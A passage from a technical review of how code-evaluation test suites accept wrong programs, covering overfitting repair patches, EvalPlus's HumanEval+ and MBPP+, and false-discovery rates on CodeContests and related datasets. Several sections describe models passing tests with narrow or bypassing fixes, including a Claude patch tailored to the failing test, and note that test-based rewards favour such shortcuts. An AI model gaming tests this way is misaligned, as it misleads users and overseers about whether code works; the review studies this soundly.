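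Wu and colleagues also describe a more successful attempt on 638 Defects4J patches. Randomly generated tests caught 274 of the 381 patches that people had labelled as overfitting, or 72%. The tests also flagged 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct. A closer look showed that the human label was wrong for ten of these and the tests were wrong for six. Some of the false alarms came from inputs that the program was never meant to receive, or from quirks in the developers' fix. The success rates of the two studies are not directly comparable, since the patches, the labels and the time allowed for generating tests all differed, but in both studies people caught wrong patches that the tests missed.

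A tool that adds tests during the repair also has no corrected program to supply the expected outputs. UnsatGuided, an extension of Nopol, takes them from the buggy program instead. In the results that Wu and colleagues cite, this reduced new breakage in 16 of 19 cases. But it improved incomplete repairs in only two cases and made them worse in two others, since some of the expected outputs may be wrong because of the bug.

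### Repair with language models

Researchers still use the vocabulary of 2015. *ComPass* (2026), which trains a model to recognise wrong patches, calls a patch plausible if it passes the original tests, and overfitting if it passes them but isn't equivalent to the developers' intended fix.

Repair by language models has the same problem. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), 16.38% of the models' faulty repairs were overfitting patches. This is a share of faulty repairs, not of accepted ones, so it is closer to a false-positive rate than to the false discovery rates above. In one example, Claude's patch for a Defects4J bug passed all the developers' tests using a narrow rule tailored to the failure they exposed.

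A language model can also write its own tests and use them to choose or revise a patch. Wu and colleagues report an experiment with 449 repository tasks in which two models, since superseded, had to pass generated tests before the researchers ran a hidden suite. The models then revised their code in response to the generated tests:

| Model | Passed generated tests | Of these, failed hidden tests | Passed after revision | Of these, failed hidden tests |
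|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (22%) | 251 | 64 (25%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33%) | 198 | 71 (36%) |

Revision produced a net gain of 22 passing patches for each model. However, the number of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o, so more than half of the gain was false by the standard of those tests. The number that also passed the hidden tests rose by 8 for Claude and 9 for GPT-4o.

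### What carries over to rewards based on tests

Like GenProg's score, a reward based on tests does not distinguish a false positive from a correct program. How often the search finds each depends on how common it is among the candidates. Almost any search will try the single edit that deletes a check, while a proper repair may need a particular piece of new code. A model should likewise produce false positives more often than correct programs whenever no test uses a feature and removing or bypassing it is easier than making it work.

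The 2015 rates do not apply to language models. GenProg had no description of the task and no model of what the code was for, and it could only delete and rearrange existing code. A language model reads the description and has learned from a great deal of human code, so many more of its candidates are correct before any tests are run. About two thirds of GPT-4o's first passing patches and over three quarters of Claude's also passed the hidden tests, whereas fewer than one in twenty of GenProg's plausible patches were correct. The tasks and the standards of correctness differ, but those differences probably don't explain so wide a gap.

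Knowing what a program is for does not prevent overfitting, though. The students in Smith and colleagues' study had clear written requirements, and their programs still failed held-out tests. The wrong patches a repair tool finds also do not affect its later runs, whereas each false positive rewarded in training affects the model's later attempts.

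## How far did scores on HumanEval and MBPP fall when tests were added?

Smith and colleagues exposed overfitted repairs with a second test suite that the repair tool had never used. In 2023, researchers at the University of Illinois and Nanjing University did something similar for HumanEval by building EvalPlus, a tool that generates extra tests for an existing benchmark. When they regraded programs by 26 language models, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and almost every other model lost points too. A much newer model still loses about ten points on HumanEval and MBPP combined, although some of its failures may be due to vague task descriptions rather than wrong programs.

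### How EvalPlus makes new tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* describes the method. For each task, EvalPlus starts from the reference solution and the original tests:

1. The researchers write a *contract* if the task needs one. A contract is a set of assertions, such as `assert n > 0`, that reject inputs the function does not have to handle. They wrote contracts for 83 of HumanEval's 164 tasks.
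2. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some of the original tests, then suggests inputs that might expose a mistake. Three prompts yield about 30 of these *seed inputs* per task.
3. *Type-aware mutation* turns the seeds into about 1,000 more inputs. EvalPlus picks an input at random and makes a small change that suits its type. For example, it adds 1 to a whole number, repeats part of a string, or replaces an item in a list with an altered copy. If the result satisfies the contract, it joins the pool and EvalPlus may alter it again.
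4. The reference solution runs on every input, and its outputs become the expected ones. A model's program must match all of them. On each test it may take up to four times as long as the reference solution, or 200 milliseconds if that is longer.
5. As an option, EvalPlus selects a much smaller suite that catches nearly as many wrong programs.

If a function accepts only palindromes, random mutations of existing inputs will rarely produce a valid one, but ChatGPT can write one. Asking ChatGPT for a thousand inputs per task would be slow and expensive, while mutation costs very little.

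The strengthened suite is called HumanEval+, and the smaller version is HumanEval+ mini:

| Tests per task | Mean | Median | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.6 | 7 | 1 | 105 |
| HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 982.5 | 12 | 1,100 |
| HumanEval+ mini | 16.1 | 13 | 5 | 110 |

The mean for HumanEval includes four tasks whose tests compare the program with the reference solution on about 100 random inputs. Without those checks, the mean is 7.3.

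### A wrong program that passed the original tests

HumanEval's task 58 asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program worked like this:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The program sorts the shared elements, but the last line puts them back into a set, and Python does not guarantee a set's order. Small numbers often come out sorted anyway. Python's standard implementation stores a small set in a table with eight slots and places each whole number according to its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore go into slots 2, 3 and 4, and come out in that order.

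In one of the original tests, the program receives the lists [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] and correctly returns [2, 3, 4]. EvalPlus added a test in which both lists are [6, 8, 1]. The program puts 8 in slot 0, ahead of 1 and 6, so it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8]. Adding more tests would not have exposed the mistake if their shared elements had all been between 0 and 7.

### The scores in 2023

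The models below are now several generations old. Each wrote one program per task by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most likely next token. The numbers of tasks follow from the published percentages:

| Model | Passed HumanEval | Passed HumanEval+ | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 (88.4%) | 125 (76.2%) | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 120 (73.2%) | 104 (63.4%) | 13% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 120 (73.2%) | 106 (64.6%) | 12% |
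| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 117 (71.3%) | 110 (67.1%) | 6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 85 (51.8%) | 70 (42.7%) | 18% |
| StarCoder 15B | 56 (34.1%) | 48 (29.3%) | 14% |
| CodeGen 16B | 54 (32.9%) | 44 (26.8%) | 19% |
| InCoder 6.7B | 26 (15.9%) | 20 (12.2%) | 23% |

If the new tests are correct, the last column gives the false discovery rate of the original tests for each model, or at least a lower bound on it. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 28.9%, is also a relative loss, not a drop in percentage points. In the AlphaCode paper, Li and colleagues had reported a false discovery rate of 30% for HumanEval after reading a different model's programs by hand.

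Weaker models tended to lose a larger share of their passes, but not consistently. Vicuna 7B, one of the weakest, lost only one of its 19 passes. Weak models mostly pass easy tasks, which may offer fewer chances for subtle mistakes.

The added tests lowered scores less when a strong model had many attempts. ChatGPT's pass@1, averaged over many samples, fell from 69.4% to 62.5%, but its pass@100 fell only from 94.0% to 91.1%, because in a hundred attempts it had usually written at least one program that passed the added tests. On problems it had solved under the original tests, StableLM 7B more often had no such program, and its pass@100 fell by a quarter, from 15.8% to 11.9%.

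### Did the ranking of models change?

The EvalPlus team reports that several models changed rank on HumanEval+. ChatGPT tied with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and beat Phind-CodeLlama on HumanEval, but both models outscored it on HumanEval+. SantaCoder also overtook InCoder 6.7B, and Vicuna 7B overtook InCoder 1.3B.

These changes rest on very few tasks. WizardCoder-CodeLlama finished two tasks ahead of ChatGPT, and the two smaller models each finished one task ahead of their rivals. The paper also reports scores averaged over 200 samples per task, which depend less on luck, and there the order within each of the four pairs stays the same:

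| Averaged pass@1 | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B / ChatGPT | 71.6% / 69.4% | 67.0% / 62.5% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B / ChatGPT | 61.6% / 69.4% | 54.5% / 62.5% |
| SantaCoder / InCoder 6.7B | 16.6% / 15.6% | 14.2% / 12.4% |
| Vicuna 7B / InCoder 1.3B | 10.9% / 10.0% | 10.3% / 7.9% |

This comparison is also imperfect, because the team tried several settings for how randomly the other models choose their words and kept the best result, but used only one setting for ChatGPT. Still, the drop in scores is much better established than the changes in ranking.

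### Which of the extra tests mattered?

To build the smaller suite, EvalPlus uses a greedy algorithm that picks tests until they meet some requirement as well as the full suite does. The team tried three requirements separately and then combined them. When choosing tests for GPT-4, it did not use any of GPT-4's own programs. Of the 20 GPT-4 programs that passed HumanEval but failed HumanEval+, the smaller suites caught these numbers:

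| What the selected tests had to do | Tests per task | GPT-4 programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Execute the same branches of the reference solution | 11.3 | 4 |
| Detect the same artificial bugs in the reference solution | 11.4 | 9 |
| Reject the same wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 16 |
| All three | 16.1 | 17 |
| (Full HumanEval+) | 764.1 | 20 |

About 16 well-chosen tests per task caught nearly as many wrong programs as 764 did, so a suite's size is a poor measure of its quality. Tests that execute every branch of the reference solution can still miss most mistakes, as they did on AtCoder and for GenProg. The most useful guide for choosing tests was the set of wrong programs that other models had written. GPT-4 was by far the best model in the study, but most of its hidden mistakes showed up on inputs that had also exposed mistakes in weaker models' programs. A suite chosen this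 way may become less effective once models make different mistakes.

### Mistakes in the reference solutions

EvalPlus takes its expected outputs from the reference solutions, so the team rewrote all of HumanEval's reference solutions and compared them with the originals on the generated inputs. They found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11% of the tasks. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on special cases such as an empty list, and three were very slow.

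Task 124 asks whether a date is valid. To catch impossible days in April, June, September and November, the original solution rejects any date that meets this condition:

```
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition is true whenever the day is greater than 30, whatever the month. The solution therefore rejects the 31st of every month, including valid dates such as 31 December 1999, and none of the original tests exposed this mistake.

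The new suites contained mistakes too. EvalPlus's changelog lists corrections to contracts, inputs or reference solutions for at least 18 HumanEval+ tasks. Task 32 needed fixes in three releases.

MBPP+, the strengthened version of MBPP, has about 35 times as many tests as the original. It needed more repairs because MBPP's own tests are less reliable. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, a 2024 paper that introduces a family of code models, describes a function that checks whether every dictionary in a list is empty. One original test expects `True` for a list that contains `{1, 2}`. According to the notes on EvalPlus's leaderboard, the team used 399 hand-checked tasks to avoid errors of this kind, then removed 21 broken ones in 2024, which left 378.

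According to the changelog, removing the 21 broken tasks should raise pass@1 by about four points. Consistent with this estimate, if no program can pass those tasks, a model that passes 70% of the original 399 will pass 74% of the remaining 378 without any improvement. Some of the earlier difference between MBPP and MBPP+ scores was therefore due to faulty tasks.

### Where scores stand now

In 2024 the gap was still about as large as it had been for GPT-4. The 33-billion-parameter model in *AutoCoder* (2024) scored 90.9% on HumanEval but 78.0% on HumanEval+, and 82.5% on MBPP but 70.6% on MBPP+. On each benchmark, about 14% of the programs that had passed the original tests failed when tests were added.

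*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports scores for a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Dong needed wrong programs that had passed some tests in order to study how well language models find mistakes in one another's code. Haiku wrote one program for each of 540 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Of these, 511 passed the original tests and 455 also passed the added ones, so the score fell from 94.6% to 84.3%. In a second round of 540 programs, 509 passed the original tests and 455 passed both sets.

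The added tests thus rejected 11% of the programs that the original tests had accepted, compared with 14% for GPT-4 in 2023. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Dong combined two benchmarks and showed Haiku, a small model, the original tests. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports that frontier models failed on 3% to 12% of first attempts at 24 tasks from HumanEval+. That corresponds to scores of 88% to 97%, but the sample is small.

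Researchers still use all four benchmarks. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates models on HumanEval and MBPP with both the original and the larger test suites. High scores are now harder to interpret because the tasks have been public for years and models may have been trained on them. On the EvalPlus leaderboard, each model's developers are responsible for preventing such training.

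The wording of a prompt can also change a score by as much as the extra tests do. Jadhav and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to put its program inside JSON, a structured data format, gave it the role of an expert and stressed that the task was important. Together, these instructions lowered its HumanEval+ score by 12.2 points more than their separate effects would predict. The researchers also had to repair the line breaks in some JSON answers before running them, because otherwise almost every program would have failed, whether or not its logic was correct. Comparing a HumanEval score from one paper with a HumanEval+ score from another is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of the tests.

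### Do the added tests require things that the description never mentions?

An added test creates a false negative if the description allows more than one answer and the program's answer differs from the reference solution's. Dong's results suggest that this is common. Over the two rounds, 110 of Haiku's programs passed the original tests and failed the added ones. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic then read each program up to 20 times without seeing the added tests, and never raised a blocking objection to 57 of them. In 44 of those 57 cases, two language models later both judged that the task description did not determine the output that the failed test expected.

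They reached the same verdict on 68 of the 110 programs. If none of those 68 should count as wrong, the original tests accepted 42 clearly wrong programs out of 1,020, or about 4% instead of 11%.

That estimate is rough, because no person checked the judgments. One of the judges was the AI agent that had designed and run the study under Dong's direction. In an earlier classification of the same 57 programs, 46 of the failures were instead attributed to inputs that the original tests had not covered. A third model, using a stricter definition, labeled the description insufficient in 38 of the 57 cases, but it gave conflicting answers on 4 of the 11 programs it was shown twice.

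*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026), a study of how models respond to vague tasks, provides some outside support for Dong's conclusion. It identified twelve MBPP tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of these were among the tasks where Haiku passed only the original tests, and Dong's judges had independently marked nine of the eleven as unclear.

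In another experiment, Dong gave a model 32 of the unclear cases, with the inputs on which Haiku's program had failed but not the expected outputs. For each case, the model added a rule to fill the apparent gap in the description. In 23 cases, the rule completely contradicted the added tests. These rules may have been bad guesses, but the same result would also be expected if the descriptions left the answer open.

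The EvalPlus team added contracts partly because many task descriptions were vague. For instance, a contract keeps negative numbers out of the tests if the description doesn't specify how to handle them. The team also suggests adding the contracts to the prompt. However, contracts only restrict inputs, so they don't help when an input is clearly valid but the description doesn't specify the correct output.

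By contrast, *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* found that HumanEval's descriptions are clear and include worked examples, and that the remaining mistakes are mostly ordinary errors of logic. One program, for example, had to count palindromes up to and including *n* but stopped at *n* − 1. The two results could both be right, because the 24 tasks in this experiment all came from HumanEval, while about 70% of Dong's came from MBPP. Crowdworkers wrote MBPP's short descriptions, and all twelve of Richter and Papadakis's examples come from that dataset. Failing an added test is therefore probably stronger evidence that a program is wrong on HumanEval+ than on MBPP+.

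### Can wrong programs still pass the larger suites?

*Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* describes the larger suites as eliminating false passes caused by missing tests. This is an overstatement, because a program can pass a thousand tests and still fail on an input that none of them checks.

Dong looked for such cases among 150 of Haiku's programs that had passed both sets of tests. An OpenAI model objected to 20 of them. Another model extracted specific inputs from the objections, and Dong ran each program and its reference solution on those inputs. The outputs differed for two programs and matched for nine. The objections to the other nine contained no usable input.

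Different outputs do not prove that a program is wrong, because the task description may again allow both answers. The search also covered only the 20 programs that had drawn an objection, so it cannot give an error rate for all 150. It does show that programs can pass the larger suites and still disagree with the reference solution. In the same study, the current reference solutions for HumanEval's task 32 and MBPP's task 590 failed their own enlarged suites, so Dong left both tasks out.

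### What happens when people repair the whole task?

EvalPlus mostly adds tests, which can only turn passes into failures. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) checked for problems that could make programs wrongly fail as well as wrongly pass. They built a benchmark of 185 Python tasks, and one researcher audited tasks that a colleague had written. The auditor looked for bugs in the reference solutions, tests for behaviour that the description didn't mention, and wrong programs that the tests would accept.

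The detailed records cover the first 138 tasks. The auditor managed to write a wrong program that passed the tests for 59 of them. For 28, the tests required something that the description did not state, and for seven, the reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests. The team repaired the descriptions, solutions and tests, dropped three tasks that it could not fix, and regraded 1,890 programs by seven models on the remaining 135:

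| | Pass after the audit | Fail after the audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass before | 1,637 | 83 | 1,720 |
| Fail before | 87 | 83 | 170 |
| Total | 1,724 | 166 | 1,890 |

The paper reports the 1,890 programs, the 83 and 87 changed verdicts, and the pass rates of 91.0% and 91.2%. The other numbers are calculated from these. If the audited tests are right, about 5% of the accepted programs were wrong and about half of the rejected ones were correct.

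The second figure probably overstates how often the original benchmark would have rejected a correct program. The models were given the repaired descriptions, so the old tests sometimes required behaviour that the descriptions no longer specified.

The average score hardly changed, but the gap between the best and worst models doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. False positives and false negatives had nearly cancelled out across all the programs, but not for individual models. An unchanged average after an audit is therefore not evidence that the original tests were sound.

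The repaired tests still had gaps. Siddeeq and colleagues made 4,008 small automatic changes to the reference solutions for all 185 tasks, and 684 of the altered programs passed every test. Some of those changes may not have affected what the program does, but the team did not check which.

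## How often do competitive programming datasets accept wrong solutions?

In 2022, Li and colleagues checked model-written programs that had passed the tests in APPS or in an early version of their own dataset, CodeContests. In each case, more than half were wrong. After they added tests to CodeContests, its share fell to 4%. Later studies ran human-written solutions on the same kind of dataset and found that the tests still accepted about 15% to 25% of the wrong ones. These results can both be true, because the first is a percentage of passing programs and the second is a percentage of wrong programs. The studies also used different programs and mostly different problems.

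### Why copied tests are weak

Contest websites publish their problems and often people's solutions, but rarely a complete test suite. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that the official tests for most problems are proprietary and impossible to collect. Codeforces shows hidden tests once a contest is over, but cuts off the long ones. Li and colleagues collected an average of 14.8 hidden tests for each training problem and 9.4 for each test problem, plus one or two examples from the problem statement.

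Some bugs appear only on long inputs. Suppose a problem allows lists of up to 200,000 numbers, but a C++ program allocates memory for only 1,000. A test of 400 characters can hold at most about 200 numbers, so the program passes every test of that length. It may crash or give a wrong answer on a list of 5,000.

### Fifty accepted programs from each dataset

To find out how much this mattered, Li and colleagues used a version of AlphaCode with one billion parameters, much smaller than their largest. The model wrote many programs for each problem. From the problems where at least one program passed all the tests, the researchers picked 50 at random per dataset and examined one accepted program for each by hand:

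| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs sampled per problem | Wrong among 50 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 15 (30%) |
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 30 (60%) |
| CodeContests, collected tests only | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 31 (62%) |
| CodeContests, as released | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 2 (4%) |

These percentages are false discovery rates (FDRs). They leave out programs that gave correct outputs too slowly, which Li and colleagues counted separately.

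The measured rate depends on how many programs are sampled per problem. Suppose the model cannot solve a certain problem, but one in 100,000 of its wrong programs happens to pass. The chance that at least one passes is 0.2% with 200 samples, about 10% with 10,000, and almost 100% with a million. If one does pass, the problem counts as solved even though the accepted program is wrong. The 30% for HumanEval and the 60% for APPS would therefore probably have been higher with a million samples. Li and colleagues point out that their own dataset had the lowest rate even though they sampled it most heavily and its problems were harder.

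The two CodeContests rows have the same number of samples, and the drop from 31 wrong programs to 2 is much too large to be due to chance. But Li and colleagues also removed problems with too few tests, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new tests alone.

### Making new tests from old ones

Li and colleagues made the new tests by randomly changing existing inputs and keeping the changed inputs for which 30 correct solutions gave the same output. For each problem, they stopped at 200 new tests or after ten hours of processor time.

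They report that 6.3% of problems got fewer than 200 new tests because their input formats were too complicated. This figure probably covers only the validation and test problems, because those average more than 190 generated tests each, while the training problems average only 79.

The 4% figure comes from the validation problems. Unlike the training problems, these had also been filtered to remove any with too few tests, so the figure describes the better-tested part of the dataset.

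Random changes to an input tend to produce similar inputs. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, changing [3, 1, 2] might give [3, 2, 2] or [1, 3, 2]. It would rarely give a list with only negative numbers, which is needed to expose a program that starts its running maximum at 0. None of the changes makes an input much longer either, so the program with room for 1,000 numbers would still pass.

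### Some of the new tests reject correct programs

A random change can also make an input invalid under the problem's rules. If the first line states how many numbers follow, and it changes from 3 to 4, the program tries to read a number that isn't there. Correct programs can handle such an input differently, so the 30 solutions may happen to agree on an output while another correct solution crashes.

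*Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper about sampling many answers from a model, reports that CodeContests tests sometimes reject correct solutions. Of the 122 test problems for which the dataset lists correct Python 3 solutions, 35 (29%) had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions. Some inputs broke the problem's rules, for example by containing a zero where the problem statement specifies a positive number. In other cases, the problem allowed several answers but the test accepted only one.

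Wang and colleagues found the same two faults on a larger scale when they built CodeContests+. For each problem, they had a language model write a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated inputs in CodeContests passed this check. They also ran their labelled submissions for 10,166 problems on the original tests. For more than 4,000 of these problems, the tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones.

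The second number looks good only because the tests rejected nearly everything. A suite that fails every program has a true negative rate (TNR) of 100%, so the TNR means little without the true positive rate (TPR). Wang and colleagues therefore counted the problems for which both rates were at least 90%. CodeContests+ had almost twice as many such problems as CodeContests when it used about 98 new tests per problem, and over 80% more when it used only 25. The paper shows how the two rates are distributed across problems but gives no overall average.

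The figure of more than 4,000 problems is hard to explain. The 30 solutions used to approve a generated test should also pass it, so a good number of correct submissions should be accepted. Some could still fail an original test on a problem with several valid answers, and differences in how the two teams ran the programs may have contributed. He and colleagues got a less extreme result. In their experiments, the CodeContests tests accepted between 86% and 90% of correct programs, but they used different problems and had recreated the tests for about half of them.

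### The same tests give different rates for different programs

HardTests, the dataset by He and colleagues, has 26,600 problems from 13 contest websites, with tests generated by GPT-4o. To compare it with CodeContests and TACO, they chose 600 problems from Codeforces and 653 from AtCoder. CodeContests has very few AtCoder problems, so they followed its published procedure to make tests for the AtCoder problems. Three language models wrote ten programs for each problem. A separate pool had ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. To determine which programs were correct, they used verdicts from Codeforces and AtCoder's official tests.

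He and colleagues report *precision*, the share of accepted programs that are correct. Subtracting it from 100% gives the FDR:

| Who wrote the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 39% | 48% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 30% | 38% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 15% | 7% |
| People | 19% | 22% | 21% |

Programs that exceed the time limit count as wrong here. Each percentage is an unweighted average over four difficulty levels, so the hardest level has as much influence as the easiest, even if very few programs passed at the hardest level.

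The three models were given the same problems and tests, yet the FDR for CodeContests was 48% for the weakest model and 15% for GPT-4o. The difference was even larger when the problems were split by difficulty, with an FDR of 0.5% for GPT-4o on the easiest problems and 89% for the smallest model on the hardest. Even tests that accepted only about 8% of wrong programs would produce an FDR of 89% if just 1% of the small model's programs for those problems were correct.

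The human submissions are for a different set of problems, so their row isn't directly comparable with the others. In that row, HardTests has no advantage over TACO. He and colleagues suggest that HardTests' larger inputs are especially good at catching slow programs. Programs that exceeded the time limit made up 30% of the models' wrong programs but only 15% of people's. However, TACO accepted only 81% of the correct human submissions, while HardTests accepted 93%.

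He and colleagues measured how the FDR changed as they added each kind of test input in HardTests. With only the short inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, the FDR for the smallest model was 58%. GPT-4o also wrote small programs that generate random inputs within the problem's limits, and adding these inputs reduced the FDR to 35%. Adding inputs designed to break typical faulty solutions reduced it to 21%. The share of correct programs accepted stayed at about 92% throughout, so the improvement did not come from rejecting more programs of every kind.

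The official verdicts are sometimes wrong too, as Xie and colleagues found for AtCoder. If AtCoder's tests wrongly accepted a model-written program, He and colleagues' comparison would count it as correct, which would make the FDRs slightly too low.

### How many wrong human solutions get through?

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, measured the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. They used people's C++ submissions for 2,000 problems from CodeContests+. Half of the problems have one correct output for each input. The other half allow several, so they need a *checker*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. The team supplied its own checkers and removed every test input that broke a problem's rules. In the table, the FPR is 100% minus the TNR in the paper:

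| Dataset | Inputs that obeyed the rules | FPR, one answer | TPR, one answer | FPR, several answers | TPR, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71% | 23.7% | 99.0% | 22.3% | 84.7% |
| TACO | 82% | 16.3% | 96.5% | 14.5% | 82.7% |
| HardTests | 97% | 20.8% | 98.3% | 24.6% | 86.6% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 14.3% | 96.0% | 16.0% | 96.6% |

The first column shows the percentage of inputs that were valid before the clean-up. It doesn't measure how well those inputs separate correct programs from wrong ones. Almost all of HardTests' inputs are valid, but it accepts about as many wrong programs as CodeContests. The other columns describe the datasets after the clean-up, so the original CodeContests probably rejects more correct programs than the table suggests.

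Removing invalid inputs can also make tests look worse at catching mistakes. In a separate experiment on the problems with several answers, it lowered the TNR of CodeContests+ from 82.18% to 82.08%, because some wrong programs had been failing only because the input was invalid.

More surprisingly, the paper marks a lower TPR as better. Shi and colleagues argue that good new tests will reject some submissions that were wrongly labelled correct. The AtCoder results show that this happens, but faulty tests also lower the TPR. TACO rejects 17% of the submissions labelled correct on problems with several valid answers, and faulty tests are a much more likely explanation than that many wrong labels. A low TPR is evidence of a good test suite only if someone has checked that the rejected programs are wrong.

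Shi and colleagues then had language models study individual wrong submissions that CodeContests+ had accepted and write inputs to break them. With these inputs added, the FPR fell to 3.7% for problems with one answer and 4.0% for those with several. The FPR would probably be higher on new wrong submissions, because the inputs target specific programs. Even the most successful model, DeepSeek V3.2, broke only 65% of the submissions it tried.

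### How can 4% and 24% both be right?

For CodeContests, Li and colleagues report an FDR (the share of accepted programs that are wrong) of 4%, and Shi and colleagues report an FPR (the share of wrong programs that are accepted) of about 24%. The different denominators explain only part of the gap. If the tests accept 99% of correct programs and 24% of wrong ones, the FDR is 4% only when about 85% of all the programs are correct. Far fewer of AlphaCode's programs were correct, since about 99% of them failed even the example tests. If 1% of programs are correct, the same acceptance rates give an FDR of 96%.

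The model's wrong programs must therefore have passed much less often than people's did. Again assuming that 1% of the programs were correct, an FDR of 4% would require an FPR of only about 0.04%. This estimate is rough because Li and colleagues examined one accepted program per problem instead of a random sample of all accepted programs. But a very low FPR is plausible for AlphaCode, because most of its samples were so wrong that almost any test would reject them. Contest participants can test their programs on the examples and fix obvious mistakes before they submit, so more of their wrong programs are nearly correct.

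The two studies also checked different kinds of problems. Li and colleagues checked validation problems, which have about 204 tests each and had passed the filter. Shi and colleagues sampled 2,000 CodeContests problems at random, so almost all of them must be training problems, which make up about 98% of the dataset. Training problems have about 96 tests on average and were not filtered this way.

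Codeforces also rejects programs for being too slow, so some of the human submissions labelled wrong probably gave correct outputs. Li and colleagues' 4% excludes programs that are correct but too slow, and including them raises the figure to 46%. Their sample was also small, and 2 wrong programs out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%.

Neither figure measures how often a current model's accepted programs are wrong. Shi and colleagues provide some evidence, because they also graded several models before and after adding their targeted tests. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so the new tests rejected about 2% of its accepted programs. The score of Qwen3-32B, run without extended reasoning, fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so they rejected about 7% of its accepted programs. The true shares of wrong programs may be higher, because the added tests target mistakes that people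 made. Still, a test suite can accept one in seven wrong human submissions while most of the programs it accepts from a strong model are correct.

These small changes can still reverse the ranking of models with close scores. Gemini 3.0 Flash was 0.2 percentage points ahead of GPT-5 mini before the new tests and 0.2 points behind afterwards, a gap too small for either ranking to be reliable.

### LiveCodeBench

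LiveCodeBench takes its problems from recent contests, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Wang and colleagues note that experts wrote tests for some of the problems that targeted each problem's particular difficulties, and that these tests cover more cases than the handwritten tests of HumanEval and MBPP.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) indirectly estimates how reliable the tests are. It inserted bugs into correct programs from LiveCodeBench and other collections, then asked models to repair them. It estimates a false positive rate of 1.85%, where a false positive is a wrong repair that passes the original tests.

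Many of the programs came from BigCodeBench, which tests the use of software libraries, so this estimate isn't an error rate for LiveCodeBench itself. It also may not apply to programs written from scratch, because the models started with code that was mostly correct.

### The measurements side by side

Where a cell has two values, they follow the order of the two groups named in the same row.

| Dataset | Source and year | Pool of programs | Quantity | Value |
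|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | Li and colleagues, 2022 | AlphaCode 1B, one accepted program for each of 50 problems | FDR, slow programs excluded | 60% |
| CodeContests, collected tests only | Li and colleagues, 2022 | Same method | FDR, slow programs excluded | 62% |
| CodeContests, validation problems | Li and colleagues, 2022 | Same method | FDR, slow programs excluded | 4% |
| CodeContests | He and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B; GPT-4o | FDR, slow programs included | 48%; 15% |
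| TACO | He and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B; GPT-4o | FDR, slow programs included | 39%; 12% |
| HardTests | He and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B; GPT-4o | FDR, slow programs included | 21%; 7% |
| CodeContests | Shi and colleagues, 2026 | Human C++ submissions; one answer, several answers | FPR after removing invalid inputs | 24%; 22% |
| TACO | Shi and colleagues, 2026 | Human C++ submissions; one answer, several answers | FPR after removing invalid inputs | 16%; 15% |
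| HardTests | Shi and colleagues, 2026 | Human C++ submissions; one answer, several answers | FPR after removing invalid inputs | 21%; 25% |
| CodeContests+ | Shi and colleagues, 2026 | Human C++ submissions; one answer, several answers | FPR after removing invalid inputs | 14%; 16% |
| Debugging tasks, partly from LiveCodeBench | *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, 2026 | Model repairs of programs with inserted bugs | Estimated rate of wrong repairs that pass | 1.85% |

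## How does code that is too slow pass tests of correctness?

A slow positive is a program that gives correct answers but exceeds the task's limits on large inputs. Tests catch it only if they set a time limit and include an input that makes the program run longer than that limit. Many test suites lack one or both.

In a programming contest, speed is part of the task, and Li and colleagues note that the time limits often rule out the simplest method. Most HumanEval problems, however, have no time limit. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of large software projects generally want fast unit tests and measure speed separately. *PerfAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for speeding up existing projects, notes that a bug fix only has to be correct, while an optimisation also has to make the code faster.

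### Why short inputs hide a slow algorithm

Suppose the task is to find out whether a list contains any number twice. This function compares all pairs:

```
def has_duplicate(xs):
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(xs)):
            if xs[i] == xs[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

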